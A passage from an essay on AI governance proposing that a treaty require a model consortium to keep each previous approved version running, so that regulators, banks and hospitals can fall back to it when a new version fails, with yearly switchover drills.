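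When China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its airlines had other aircraft to fly. To give regulators a comparable option, the treaty could require the consortium to keep the previous approved version of each model running for at least 18 months. The bank could then have gone back to the February version as soon as somebody noticed the error. Old versions have faults too, and some will be easier to attack, so the consortium would have to keep repairing them. Supervisors could also make banks and hospitals switch to the old version for one day a year, to check that it works before they need to ban the new one.
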